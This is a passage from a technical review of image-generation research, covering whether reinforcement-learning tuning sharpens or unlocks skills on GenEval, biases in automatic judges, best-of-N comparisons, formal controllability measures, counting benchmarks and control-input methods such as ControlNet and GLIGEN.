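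Attribute binding is a mixed case. The base model does as well with eight images per prompt as the tuned model does with one, but tuning also raises pass@32 by 0.08. The tuned model solved nine of the ten prompts that the base model missed, although on average only 24% of its images for those ten were correct. Under GenEval's official rule, the skill would count as sharpened, because the base model failed several of those prompts only by including an extra object.

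Results for text rendering are also mixed. Zhang and Liu used 200 new prompts to test the Flow-GRPO version trained to render text, and counted an image as a success only if its wording was exact. The success rate for a single image rose from 19% to 64%, which the base model needs 12 images per prompt to match. Pass@32 rose from 0.79 to 0.97, and the tuned model rendered 37 of the 42 strings that the base model had never rendered correctly. Pass@32 rose by 0.11 for strings of up to 13 characters and by 0.26 for those of 17 or more, where the base model had more room for improvement.

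### Why position is different

The base model failed all 32 attempts at each of 31 position prompts. The tuned model solved all 31, and on average 93% of its images for them were correct. For the cup and the umbrella, all 32 images were correct.

For position prompts, tuning raised the share of images that contained each object exactly once from 40% to 96%. Among those images, the share with the requested arrangement rose from 39% to 98%. The first improvement resembles the sharpened two-object skill, while the second is a change in layout. Given "a dog right of a tie", the base model usually drew a dog wearing a tie. The detector found both objects in 30 of the base model's 32 images but never found the requested arrangement. The tuned model placed the dog and the tie side by side on a plain background, in nearly the same composition for every seed.

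The strongest evidence for unlocking is that success on position prompts after tuning hardly depended on success before it.

| Correct base images out of 32 | Position prompts, success after tuning | Other five skills, success after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93% | 31% |
| 1–2 | 91% | 44% |
| 3–8 | 97% | 82% |
| 9–16 | 95% | 93% |
| 17–32 | 100% | 97% |

The reweighting formula, which multiplies the odds of success by one factor, can't produce this pattern. Raising a prompt from 12 correct images in 32 to 95% correct takes a factor of about 32. The same factor would raise a 2.3% success rate to only 43%. Yet eleven position prompts on which the base model failed all 128 times reached an average of 92%. The actual reward gave partial credit, so the comparison is rough, but the difference is large.

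### Prompts that the KL penalty held back

Three colour prompts still scored zero after tuning. For "a purple bear", both models drew a purple toy on every seed, and GenEval's detector classed it as a teddy bear. For "a brown orange", the fruit stayed orange. Zhang and Liu attribute these failures to the KL penalty, which discourages the model from changing how it draws a familiar word.

The Flow-GRPO version trained without a KL penalty supports this explanation. It drew an animal instead of a toy in all 32 images of the purple bear, and it produced a correct brown orange 31 times by drawing a dried slice. However, all its images had the same pale background, and different seeds gave nearly identical compositions. Its success rate was more than 10 percentage points below the base model's on ten prompts, while the version with the penalty fell that far behind on one. On "a white sandwich",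 the base model succeeded 28% of the time, the version with the penalty 84%, and the version without it 3%.

Even with the penalty, images for the same prompt became more alike. The average distance between them, measured with DINOv2, fell from 0.36 to 0.24. Removing wrong images explains little of this, because the distance between correct images alone still fell from 0.34 to 0.24 on the 127 prompts where both models had at least three correct images.

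### What training improves first

The public models come only from the end of training, so Zhang and Liu trained their own versions on a single GPU to see the order in which skills improve. They used 60 of GenEval's 80 object types and held out the other 20. A run on all skills used 14,000 images and raised success on unseen GenEval prompts from 51% to 56%. Two images from the base model were enough to match one from the tuned model on every skill. On prompts that the base model had never solved, the success rate reached only 2%.

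A longer run used only position prompts for training. The table separates prompts whose two objects were both in the training set from those whose objects were both held out. "Unsolved" means the base model had no success in 32 images.

| Training images | Practised objects, all prompts | Practised objects, unsolved prompts | Held-out objects, all prompts | Held-out objects, unsolved prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
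| 0 | 17% | 0% | 17% | 0% |
| 26,000 | 24% | 3% | 25% | 4% |
| 44,000 | 30% | 14% | 25% | 6% |
| 64,000 | 40% | 23% | 31% | 9% |
| 78,000 | 53% | 45% | 40% | 14% |
| 95,000 | 54% | 41% | 42% | 13% |

Sharpening came first and was about equal for both groups. Unlocking began later and was much faster for practised objects. The model saw each prompt only about once, so it did not simply learn particular prompts. Nine test prompts combined practised objects in ways not seen in training, and they reached 53%, the same as the other 50.

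Progress nearly stopped between 78,000 and 95,000 images, and Zhang and Liu don't know why. The public model, which was trained on all 80 object types with larger groups of images, reached 94% on the first set of prompts and 89% on the second, so the stall was not a general limit. The experiment can't show whether performance on held-out objects would eventually catch up with performance on practised ones. It was also a single run, with only 13 unsolved prompts in the practised group and 17 in the held-out group, so the exact timing may differ if it is repeated.

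These results make early training curves harder to interpret. A developer who stops training after the first rise in reward may see only sharpening and conclude that the model can't learn the skill.

### An explanation based on shared parameters

Zhang and Liu suggest that successes on other prompts, acting through the shared network weights, teach the model to solve prompts on which all its images had the wrong arrangement. To a first approximation, one training step on prompt c changes the log-probability of a denoising path for another prompt by

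η · (g_path · g_c)

where η is the learning rate, g_c is the direction in which the weights move to improve the reward on c, and g_path is the direction that makes the other path more likely. If the two directions are similar, their product is positive, and success on one prompt makes success on the other more likely.

If the base model often ignores the words "left of", correcting this on some position prompts may help with the others, but it does nothing to make the model draw an animal instead of a purple toy.

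On this account, unlocking requires many prompts that fail for the same reason, some successes on those prompts, and enough of them in training. Position prompts meet all three conditions. The base model already succeeded on 16% of its attempts at them, and they made up 41% of the training prompts. But the controlled run suggests that the model did not learn a general rule for "left of" all at once, because it did not improve as quickly on held-out objects as on practised ones.

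The explanation fits the results, but Zhang and Liu did not measure whether the gradients for different prompts point in similar directions. Position had a common failure, many training prompts and plenty of room to improve. Any of these could explain why it behaved differently, and their public models don't show which one did. A direct test would vary the share of position prompts while keeping everything else fixed.

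### People compare best-of-16 with one tuned image

Zhang and Liu scored images with the same detector that supplied the training reward, which could favour the tuned model. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) used human labels to study the same base model and the same public Flow-GRPO version. Its 398 new prompts followed GenEval's templates. Most described harder combinations of familiar objects, and 140 used everyday objects that GenEval's detector doesn't recognise. Three people who did not know the study's hypotheses supplied 6,371 labels.

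A user can't rely on the judge to choose an image, so Bhatnagar used a separate vision-language model with eight billion parameters. Bhatnagar asked it whether each of 16 base images showed the prompt and chose the image with the highest probability of "yes". In the first human check, people judged the chosen image correct for 70.4% of prompts and a single tuned image correct for 75.9%, a gap of 5.5 points. For a second check, Bhatnagar fixed the plan before drawing the images, and the gap was 6.5 points.

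The results behind the averages are sharply split. A negative number in the table shows by how many percentage points one tuned image outperformed the chosen base image.

| Who chose the base image | All 398 prompts | 319 prompts without a position | 79 position prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B model, from 16 (first check) | −5.5 | +2.2 | −36.7 |
| 8B model, from 16 (second check) | −6.5 | +1.6 | −39.2 |
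| 38B model, from 16 | −2.3 | +5.6 | −34.2 |
| The two automatic judges, from 8 | −9.3 | +0.3 | −48.1 |
| The two automatic judges, from 32 | −4.8 | +4.1 | −40.5 |
| A person, from 8 | 0.0 | +10.0 | −40.5 |

When the prompt didn't specify a position, the chosen base image was always at least as good as the tuned one. A person needed to look through only about three base images to match one tuned image. On position prompts, a person found a correct image among eight base images for 52% of prompts, while a single tuned image was correct for 92%. In this part of the study, one person saw the base images for a prompt one after another, which may have led to more generous judgments. The other rows don't have this problem and show the same difference between prompts with and without a position.

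On prompts that didn't specify positions, the picker was the main limit, because the base model often produced a correct image that the picker didn't select. A better picker could therefore close much of the gap on these prompts. It could not do the same on prompts that specified positions, because the base model often produced no correct image to select.

Tuning did worse than selection on prompts for specific numbers of two kinds of object, such as three books and four bottles. People judged the selected base-model image correct for 37% of these prompts and the tuned model's image correct for 18%. This may be because Flow-GRPO's counting prompts each named only one kind of object, but Bhatnagar did not test this explanation.

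Bhatnagar also switched between the two models partway through generation, on 33 prompts for which tuning had greatly improved the images. When the tuned model ran the first 8 of 40 steps and the base model finished the image, 89% of the gain remained. In the opposite order, 30% remained. Tuning therefore acted mostly in the early steps that set the layout, which fits the tuned model's large advantage on position prompts.

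### Twenty prompts that only the tuned model solved

With up to 128 attempts per prompt, the tuned model solved 20 prompts that the base model did not, and the base model solved 3 that the tuned model did not. After the labellers agreed on clearer rules for colours and counts, the first figure stayed at 20 and the second rose to 5.

Bhatnagar then gave the base model 1,024 attempts at each of the 20 prompts, and it solved ten. Eight of the remaining ten combined a position with unusual colours, such as "a green laptop left of a pink pizza". People checked only the images the automatic judges accepted, so they may have missed some correct ones.

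Whether tuning unlocked an ability thus depends partly on how many images are sampled from the base model. For at least half of these prompts, the base model could generate a correct image only about once in several hundred attempts. A user is unlikely to generate that many, and a picker would still have to find the correct one. In practice, tuning provided a gain that sampling could not, even where it did not create an entirely new ability.

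### Judges that err in opposite directions

Bhatnagar used two automatic judges. One applied GenEval's rules with a different object detector, and the other was a vision-language model that answered separate questions about each prompt. The two judges gave very different answers on the images from the first human check.

| Judge | Chosen base image minus tuned image | Correct images accepted (base / tuned) | Wrong images accepted (base / tuned) |
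|---|---|---|---|
| People | −5.5 | – | – |
| Detector | −10.8 | 79% / 90% | 14% / 9% |
| Vision-language model | +0.5 | 95% / 95% | 35% / 19% |

The detector rejected more of the base model's correct images than of the tuned model's, which made the tuned model's lead look twice as large as it was. Most of the imbalance came from prompts with colours. The detector used the same colour classifier as the training reward, and the tuned model may have learned to draw colours that such a classifier recognises easily. Replacing the classifier with one trained elsewhere reduced the imbalance but did not remove it.

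The vision-language judge made the opposite mistake and accepted faulty images, probably because of how the images had been selected. Another vision-language model had chosen each base image from 16 candidates. When it chose a wrong one, the fault tended to be one that such models miss, so the judge missed it too. Two further vision-language judges, one from a different family and one four times as large, were also too lenient. A judge can therefore be accurate on random images but unreliable on images that a similar model has selected.

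In the second check, the detector again put the tuned model about 10 points ahead, but the vision-language judge put the base model 3.5 points ahead. People found the tuned model 6.5 points ahead. Averaged over the two checks, the detector overstated the tuned model's lead by 4.5 points and the vision-language judge understated it by 8.

GenEval's official code has a similar bias. On prompts with familiar objects, the official code and the training reward accepted 56% to 70% of the correct images chosen from the base model's output, but 81% to 86% of the tuned model's correct images. Bhatnagar also found that Flow-GRPO's reward code swaps the red and blue channels before passing the image to the detector. With the official code, the base model scores 0.68 on GenEval instead of 0.65, while the tuned model's score barely changes.

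These errors probably affect Zhang and Liu's results too. Their detector may have missed correct base images, especially for colours and attribute binding, which would overstate how many base images it takes to match one tuned image. Their finding on positions is more reliable, because people also saw a large gap there and, in Bhatnagar's study, the detector judge's position check wrongly rejected fewer than 1% of correct images.

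A fixed benchmark can also become less accurate as generators change. Human raters checked GenEval in 2023 using images from the generators of that time, and Bhatnagar notes that it has since drifted away from human judgement. To address this, Kamath and colleagues introduced GenEval 2 in 2025, with a wider range of content and more requirements in each prompt.

GenEval 2 replaces the detector with questions to a vision-language model. It takes the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model assigns to the correct answers, so one failed requirement lowers the score sharply. For example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give a score of 0.52, while their ordinary average is 0.70. But a vision-language model may still score images too high when a similar model has selected them.

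### Harder prompts and larger numbers of samples

In *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?*, Wang and Ying (2026) used GenEval 2 to compare Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with versions tuned by four reinforcement learning methods, including Flow-GRPO and DiffusionNFT, when each model can draw many images. The tuned versions had all been trained on GenEval. They drew 128 images for each of 800 prompts and calculated the average score of the best of N images.

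| Images to choose from | Base model | Flow-GRPO | QUPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.180 | 0.235 | 0.229 |
| 8 | 0.419 | 0.441 | 0.462 |
| 16 | 0.498 | 0.507 | 0.533 |
| 32 | 0.568 | 0.566 | 0.596 |
| 128 | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.700 |

Flow-GRPO was ahead with one image, but the base model caught up at about 32 images and was ahead at 128. The other three methods tuned on GenEval also eventually fell behind the base model. The last column shows QUPO, Wang and Ying's own method.

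Tuning can raise the average score while removing the rare excellent images, so the base model can do better when only the best of several images counts. Suppose the base model scores 0.2 on 90% of its images and 0.9 on the rest, while the tuned model always scores 0.5. With one image, the base model averages 0.27, which is below the tuned model's score. With 16, it has an 81% chance of producing at least one image that scores 0.9, so its best score averages 0.77, while the tuned model's is still 0.5.

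Wang and Ying express this through quantiles. Let ΔQ(u) be the tuned model's advantage at position u when each model's images are ranked from worst (0) to best (1). The advantage when choosing the best of N is then

A_N = ∫ ΔQ(u) · N·u^(N−1) du

with u running from 0 to 1. For N = 1, all positions count equally. For N = 128, nearly all the weight is on the top few per cent, where Flow-GRPO's advantage on GenEval 2 was negative.

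On prompts with three or four elements, the tuned models had a clear lead with one image, but that lead largely vanished as the number of images grew. On prompts with nine or ten elements, tuning made little difference with one image, and the base model was ahead with 128. This suggests that skills learned on GenEval's short templates don't carry over well to prompts with many elements.

Bhatnagar did not see such a reversal. The tuned model's lead in pass@k shrank from 26.8 points at k = 1 to 11.8 at k = 32. Bhatnagar's prompts were closer to the training templates, and images had to pass a detector that favours the tuned model, while Wang and Ying used a graded score from a vision-language model. Either difference could help explain why the results differ.

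In Wang and Ying's main test, the judge also chose the best image, and a user could make the same choice only with access to that judge. When one vision-language model chose the image and a different one judged it, the reversal remained for Flow-GRPO. That makes the result more relevant to practice, but Bhatnagar's findings show that two such models can make the same mistakes. Human labels would be needed to tell how much of the reversal is real.

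QUPO suggests that tuning can avoid this loss. Ordinary training rewards each image for its own score, while QUPO rewards it for how much it raises the expected best score in groups of 1 to 16 images, so a rare excellent image earns more credit. On GenEval 2, the resulting model stayed ahead of the base model up to 128 images. On ConceptMix, another benchmark of complex prompts, it scored 0.856 at 128 images, about level with the base model's 0.854. QUPO mostly preserved what the base model could do with many samples and added little to it.

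### When training pays for itself

Training has a fixed cost, while best-of-N adds a cost to every request. Bhatnagar measured 1.75 seconds per image on an A100 GPU. Choosing among 16 takes 28.7 seconds, including the picker. If training takes H GPU-hours, it pays for itself after

3,600·H / (28.7 − 1.75)

requests. Each 1,000 GPU-hours therefore takes about 134,000 requests to recover. The owner of the Flow-GRPO code estimates that training on GenEval takes about 2,000 GPU-hours, or roughly 267,000 requests. A newer method reports a similar GenEval score after about 90 hours on faster GPUs, which would lower the break-even point to around 36,000.

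A large service would quickly exceed any of these numbers. For a small project, selection may take less compute, and it keeps more variety among correct images. However, the calculation assumes that both options give equally good results, and for positions, selecting from 16 base images takes more compute and still gives worse results.

### Larger models, learned preferences and video

Most of this evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Bhatnagar repeated the main comparison on the larger FLUX.1-dev and found that the best of 16 base-model images scored about 8 points below a single image from the tuned model, again mostly because of position prompts. Only automatic judges scored those images. On BAGEL, which handles both text and images, Wang and Ying found that the base model overtook the tuned one when each had 64 images to choose from, scoring 0.717 to 0.689. These checks suggest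 that the patterns are not limited to one model, but they don't show how the balance between sharpening and unlocking changes with model size. A stronger base model may already solve most position prompts, in which case tuning could only sharpen an ability it already has.

Learned preference rewards are harder to study with pass@k, which needs a clear line between correct and incorrect images. Wang and Ying used average scores instead. They took models tuned on PickScore and tested them on new prompts, scoring the images with a different preference model, HPSv2. The tuned models kept a similar lead over the base model from 1 image to 128, unlike on GenEval 2. A general change in style could produce this result by raising the score of every image, including the best. HPSv2 also makes errors, so the lead may not last when people judge the images.

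None of the three studies tested video. A video judge has to check movement and the order of events as well as objects, and generating 128 clips per prompt would take far more compute than generating 128 images. The results on positions don't show whether tuning can get a model to produce a requested movement. Camera paths and physical interactions may fail in the same way across many prompts, as positions do, or each may need its own examples.

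## How controllability is defined and measured

Controllability concerns the whole range of values that a user might choose, which a satisfaction rate doesn't measure. A generator that satisfies users on 99 prompts out of 100 has a 99% satisfaction rate even if it always draws six or eight cups when asked for seven. Many people shown six attractive cups won't count them, so they may not notice the error. Pass@k would reveal the failure on that prompt, but not which other numbers a user can get or whether asking for a number is the way to get it.

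Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, separate what a model can produce from what a user can get out of it. If each term is the value of an image to the user, then

shortfall = (best possible − best producible) + (best producible − obtained)

The first bracket is the producibility gap and the second is the steerability gap. To isolate the steerability gap, the researchers sampled an image from a model, so the model could certainly produce it, and asked a person to reproduce it with the same model in five prompts. Across ten image models and 554 target images, other people rated the attempts unsatisfactory 60% of the time. The fifth attempt was closer to the target than the first in only 62% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%.

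Part of this gap exists because few people can describe a picture completely in words. But 54% of the time, raters judged that a user's first prompt described the target better than it described the resulting image, so the models also failed to draw what the words described.

### Reachable, controllable and calibrated

*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit from Apple, defines controllability more formally, using terms from control theory. The control input is whatever the user can change, such as the number in a prompt. The starting state is the context in which the control acts, such as an earlier conversation. A readout program measures an attribute of the finished image, such as the number of cups that a detector finds.

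The reachable set contains every value of the attribute that some control input can produce from one starting state. The controllable set contains the values reachable from every starting state or, in the practical version, from a large share of them, such as 90%. Calibration is how closely the value obtained matches the value requested. The table shows how many cups each of three imaginary generators draws.

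| Cups requested | Generator A | Generator B | Generator C, plain background | Generator C, busy kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| 7 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| 8 | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 |

Generator A can't reach seven. Generator B reaches all four numbers but is badly calibrated, because a user who wants seven cups has to ask for six. Generator C is perfect on a plain background, but in the kitchen it never draws more than six, so its controllable set contains only five and six.

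### How many images a test needs

Nobody can try every prompt, so Cheng and colleagues draw control inputs at random and record which values appear. Suppose a value has a probability of at least p of appearing in each sample. The chance that m samples all miss it is at most (1 − p)^m. With N possible values, the chance of missing at least one such value is at most N·(1 − p)^m. Keeping this below δ requires

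m ≥ max(N, log(δ/N)/log(1 − p))

The first term is N because fewer than N samples can't contain N different values. For counts from 0 to 20, N is 21. With δ = p = 0.05, the second term is −6.04/−0.0513 = 117.8, so the test needs 118 images.

The result depends heavily on the threshold p. A perfect generator that receives all 21 requests equally often produces each count 4.8% of the time, just under the 5% threshold, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply. Lowering p to 0.01 fixes this but raises the number of images needed to about 600.

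Testing the controllable set takes more work, because the researcher also has to sample starting states and keep only the values reached from all of them. The required number of starting states is

k ≥ log(ε·δ_C)/log(1 − α)

where α is the share of starting states that may fail, ε is the tolerated error in the resulting set, and δ_C is the chance that this step goes wrong. Errors in the separate reachable sets add up, so each set also needs more samples. With α = 0.1, ε = 0.05 and 95% confidence overall, 64 starting states with 212 images each are enough, or about 13,600 images for one attribute.

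### Counts, positions and saturation

To test counting, Cheng and colleagues used prompts of the form "White background. [N] [object]s.", with N from 0 to 20 and 80 classes of everyday objects. FLUX-s did best of the image models they tested, with a median error of 3.52 objects over the 80 classes and a correlation above 0.9 between the requested and detected numbers.

These two figures are compatible. A generator that always drew 65% of the requested number would have a perfect correlation and an average error of 3.5, while one that always drew ten objects would have an average error of 5.2. Asking FLUX-s for more objects usually produced more, but a user could not rely on getting the right number.

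The models controlled position less well. The prompts asked for an object in the centre or in one of the four corners, but the models tended to place it in the centre whatever the request. FLUX-s placed objects in all five positions, but not reliably in the one requested.

The prompts specified saturation as a percentage. FLUX-s and SDXL produced the full range from grey to vivid, but the correlation between requested and produced saturation was below 0.1. The paper's main text calls saturation "not controllable", while its appendix calls these two models theoretically controllable because every level was reachable. Both descriptions point to the same calibration failure, since a model can produce every level while the user has almost no control over which one appears.

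These experiments used only short prompts as controls, and their guarantees hold only for the chosen prompts, readout and starting states. A word such as "vivid" might have worked better than "80% saturation", which probably rarely appears in captions. The image tests varied the object but always began from the same empty context, so only the text experiments varied the starting state. In the text experiments, after five examples and four rounds of feedback, two small language models could reach every level of formality from at least 90% of conversation openings, but a third could not.

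The image models were also small or old by late-2026 standards. Cheng and colleagues did not compare models before and after preference tuning, so their results can't show whether tuning makes a generator easier or harder to control.

### Following a number without matching it

Scoring only exact counts is uninformative when nearly every image has the wrong number of objects. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Same Layout, Different Count*, therefore tested whether asking for more objects at least produces more. They generated images from the same starting noise, changed only the number in the prompt, and had people count the objects. The "order" columns show how often the larger request produced more objects, among pairs whose counts differed. A generator that ignored the number would score about 50%.

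| Model | Order, requests of 2–8 | Order, requests of 12–25 | Exactly right, requests of 12–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 90% | 47% | 0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 80% | 57% | 4% |
| SDXL | 89% | 65% | 3% |
| FLUX.2 [klein] | 89% | 73% | 13% |
| Qwen-Image | 99% | 78% | 21% |

For comparison, the researchers simulated an estimator whose guesses centre on the right number but are typically off by a factor of about 1.35 to 1.57. It was exactly right in only 5% to 7% of cases, hardly more than Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, but it put 72% to 80% of pairs in the right order. Average error can also mislead, since always drawing sixteen objects gives a mean relative error of 0.27, lower than the 0.38 of the less precise version of this estimator. The human counts cover only 16 types of object, so the differences between neighbouring models in the table are uncertain.

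Controllability depends on the control input as well as the generator. When asked for a large number of objects, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium drew the correct number in 4% of images if it started from pure noise with only the prompt to guide it, and in 59% if it started from a noisy grid of the object.

Commercial systems also become less accurate at producing the requested number of objects as that number grows. *NumBench* (Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues, 2026) tested nine systems, five of them commercial, on requests for 1 to 100 objects. The score is roughly 1 minus the relative error in the count. On prompts with one kind of object, every commercial system scored below 0.75 for requests up to 25 and at most 0.16 for requests above 75. Some of the commercial images date from early 2025, and scores for requests above 50 are rough because people disagreed about the counts.

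The readout can also be wrong. Replacing the three detectors in *NumBench* with any one of them shifted the overall score by at least 0.10. *Verifier Choice is a Benchmark Design Variable* (2026) tested a vision-language model that answered yes-or-no questions about whether an image contained a given number of objects. The model answered 97% of questions correctly, but each image had several questions, and it accepted the correct count and rejected all others for only about 90% of images. For dresser fronts, that share was 63%.

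### The strongest models on GenOlympiad

*GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) tested more than 20 systems, including the strongest image models of October 2026, on 801 prompts chosen for their difficulty. The prompts cover nine areas, including quantity, physical consistency, three-dimensional space, text and hidden calculation. One prompt describes 23 dice that add up to 131, and another describes a compass on a boat with its needle pointing at the setting sun.

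Scoring starts with easy questions, such as whether the picture shows many dice. An image that fails any of them gets zero. For most of the hard questions, a vision-language model marks the evidence on the image, for example by drawing a box around each die, and checks its own marks. An ordinary program then does the counting or geometry. If the marking fails repeatedly, the score excludes the task. On 117 questions that needed such marks, this procedure's answers matched people's 91.5% of the time, compared with 68.4% when the same model answered directly.

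The strict score is the percentage of tasks in which the image meets every hard requirement. The relaxed score gives partial credit.

| System | Strict | Relaxed | Quantity (strict) | Space and 3D (strict) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 23.9 | 40.0 | 17.1 | 11.2 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 15.1 | 28.4 | 10.4 | 9.9 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 14.9 | 29.6 | 13.2 | 18.4 |
| GPT-Image-2.5, prompts rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.0 | 48.9 | 24.3 | 12.5 |
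| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 1.0 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra, drawing with code | 40.5 | 56.1 | 40.8 | 26.7 |

Rewriting the prompts more than doubled GPT-Image-2.5's strict score. On hidden calculation, the score rose from 6.5 to 55.8, which suggests that the image model could often draw the right picture once a language model had worked out what it should contain. Rewriting did not help with space and 3D, where the strict score fell and the relaxed score barely changed.

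GPT-6 Astra, a language model that wrote a program to draw each picture, did better than any image model. However, its pictures were less attractive, scoring 4.61 out of 10 for aesthetics compared with 5.51 for GPT-Image-2.5. Pleasing and correct output are still related, since Hu and colleagues found that models rated higher in public voting arenas usually also scored higher on GenOlympiad. Nano Banana Pro was an exception. It led the image models on GenOlympiad but ranked only in the middle of the arenas.

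GenOlympiad's developers kept prompts that some of five leading models failed, and they warn that this filter may lower those models' scores. Nano Banana Pro's score of 23.9 therefore doesn't mean that it fails three quarters of ordinary requests. GenOlympiad also uses separate problems instead of varying one attribute across its range, so it doesn't measure reachable sets or calibration. It also doesn't compare models before and after preference tuning, and Hu and colleagues do not attribute the failures to tuning.

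### Four requirements for built-in control

Cheng and colleagues name three assumptions that developers usually make without testing: that the desired output is reachable, that it is reachable from any starting state, and that the output follows the setting. The first three items below restate these assumptions as requirements for a control that developers build into a generator. The fourth is an addition to their framework.

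1. Every value that a user may want is reachable.
2. It is reachable from any starting prompt.
3. The output is proportional to the setting or, for something like a count, equal to it.
4. Other attributes stay unchanged.

A generator that can draw only one picture would be trivially easy to steer to that picture, but it would fail the first requirement. When Vafa and colleagues limited a model to fewer random seeds, users could steer it more accurately, but it could produce fewer of the images people might want. A generator that has lost variety in preference tuning might appear easier to steer for the same reason.

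Other work supports the fourth requirement. *FreeSliders* (Ezra, Zisling and colleagues, 2025) lists preservation of unrelated content as one of three properties of a good slider, along with range and smoothness. *SliderEdit++* (2026) measures preservation by moving one slider, holding the others still, and recording how much the attributes that should stay fixed change.

Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, studied language models and split the error into miscalibration and side effects. The same calculation works for images. Suppose a user wants brightness to rise by 0.4 and saturation to stay the same, but both rise by 0.3. Then

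miscalibration = (0.4 − 0.3)/0.4 = 0.25

side effects = 0.3/√(0.3² + 0.3²) = 0.71

Miscalibration is the error along the requested direction divided by the size of the requested change. The side-effect score is the unwanted change divided by the total change. Measuring brightness alone would miss side effects, which are the larger problem.

Chang and colleagues also tuned a model with reinforcement learning, penalizing outputs by their distance from the requested values. On two attributes of text, the tuned model did about as well as choosing the best of 128 attempts, but side effects remained. At least in text, then, a reward can improve control if it measures distance from the request instead of general approval.

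Other features can't always stay unchanged, because some requests force them to change. Replacing two cups with twenty covers more of the table, and Ezra and colleagues note that turning a person into a demon will alter the person's identity. The requirement therefore rules out only changes that the request doesn't need.

A generator can also meet the fourth requirement while failing the third. When Yue and Vance asked Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for twenty-five objects instead of twelve, the picture largely kept its layout, but the number of objects in it was about as likely to fall as to rise.

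A model that fails to follow a prompt may still respond to a built-in control. In *Measured Sliders*, Chen, Wei and Yin (2026) trained sliders for saturation and other measurable properties on SDXL, one of the models that had almost entirely ignored saturation percentages in prompts.

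## Generators that take controls as inputs

Developers can build control into a generator by giving it an input other than free text, such as a depth map, a set of boxes or a camera path, and training it on images for which they know that input. The objective is still the squared denoising error. If the network receives a noisy picture of a cup and a box around the cup, using the box improves its estimate of the noise, so the network learns to use it. This training needs no reward, and the generator doesn't have to produce a correct image before it can learn.

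### A side network for edges, depth and pose

ControlNet, which Zhang, Rao and Agrawala (2023) introduced in *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, adds control to a finished generator without changing its weights. The control is itself a picture: an edge drawing, a depth map that records how far each point is from the camera, or a stick figure that shows a pose. It enters in four steps:

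1. A small network shrinks the control picture to the size of the compressed image on which the generator works.
2. A trainable copy of the generator's encoder receives the noisy image together with the control. The original generator stays frozen.
3. The copy's outputs go through connecting layers whose weights all start at zero.
4. The generator adds the results to its own internal features and continues as usual.

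For a single block F with frozen weights Θ and copied weights Θ_c, this gives

output = F(x; Θ) + Z₂( F(x + Z₁(c); Θ_c) )

where x is the block's input, c is the control, and Z₁ and Z₂ are the connecting layers. At the start Z₂ returns zero, so the generator draws exactly what it drew before. The layer can still learn, because the slope of w·a with respect to the weight w is a, which is usually not zero even when w is.

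Zhang and colleagues replaced half the training prompts with empty text, so the copy had to learn to recognise content from the control alone. The model's outputs didn't follow the control at first, then abruptly began to, usually within 10,000 training steps.

Zhang and colleagues asked users to rank images by how faithfully they followed a sketch. A more objective test extracts the control from the generated image and compares it with the one supplied. In *PixelControl*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) ran this test on 2,000 images for their own system and six earlier ones.

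| System | Depth error | Match of region outlines | Match of edges | Depth error, small and medium objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlNet | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 1.49 |
| Best of the other five | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| PixelControl | 0.14 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.14 |

The depth error is the average error as a share of the requested depth. ControlNet's error of 1.49 on smaller objects means it often lost them altogether while keeping the general layout. PixelControl works on pixels instead of a compressed image, strengthens the control signal where the control picture changes sharply, and adds a training loss that compares the re-extracted control with the original at four resolutions. Its base generator with plain control injection already reached a depth error of 0.22, so the strengthened signal and the added loss account for only part of its lead. PixelControl also trained on depth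 maps from the estimator used to score the test. ControlNet predates that estimator, so the comparison somewhat favors PixelControl.

A newer base generator doesn't necessarily follow every control better. In *FlashControl* (2026), moving the same method from Stable Diffusion 2.1 to FLUX.2 [klein] cut its depth error from 34.1 to 29.2 but left its edge error at about 77. The side network may become unnecessary. *Let RGB Be the Language of Vision* (2026) gave general image editors a depth map as an ordinary picture and a text instruction, and they could use the map without an added network. The Qwen editor still trailed the best specialised systems.

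### Boxes with labels

GLIGEN, by Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), takes a prompt plus a list of boxes, each with a label such as "cup". The model passes each label through its ordinary text encoder and combines the result with the coordinates of the box's corners:

box token = MLP(text features of the label, encoded coordinates)

MLP is a small network. A new attention layer, placed between two frozen ones, lets every patch of the image draw on the other patches and the box tokens:

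patches = patches + tanh(γ)·attention(patches, box tokens)

The number γ starts at zero, so this layer too has no effect until training changes γ. Because labels and prompts share a text encoder, GLIGEN could place objects that never appeared in its box training. Its images were sometimes less attractive than the original generator's, but Li and colleagues found they could recover quality by using the new layers only for the first part of denoising, when the layout forms.

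*EchoGen*, by Zou, Liu and colleagues (2026), is the successor with the best results on the COCO photo collection. It generates an image as a sequence of tokens and takes the boxes as part of its input sequence. It is also trained on the reverse task, finding a described object in an image. In the evaluation, a separate detector locates the requested objects in the generated images, and average precision (AP) measures how well the detected boxes match the requested ones under both lenient and strict thresholds. EchoGen scored 54.6, compared with 51.4 for PlanGen (an earlier model of the same type), 50.0 for InstanceDiffusion and 31.0 for GLIGEN.

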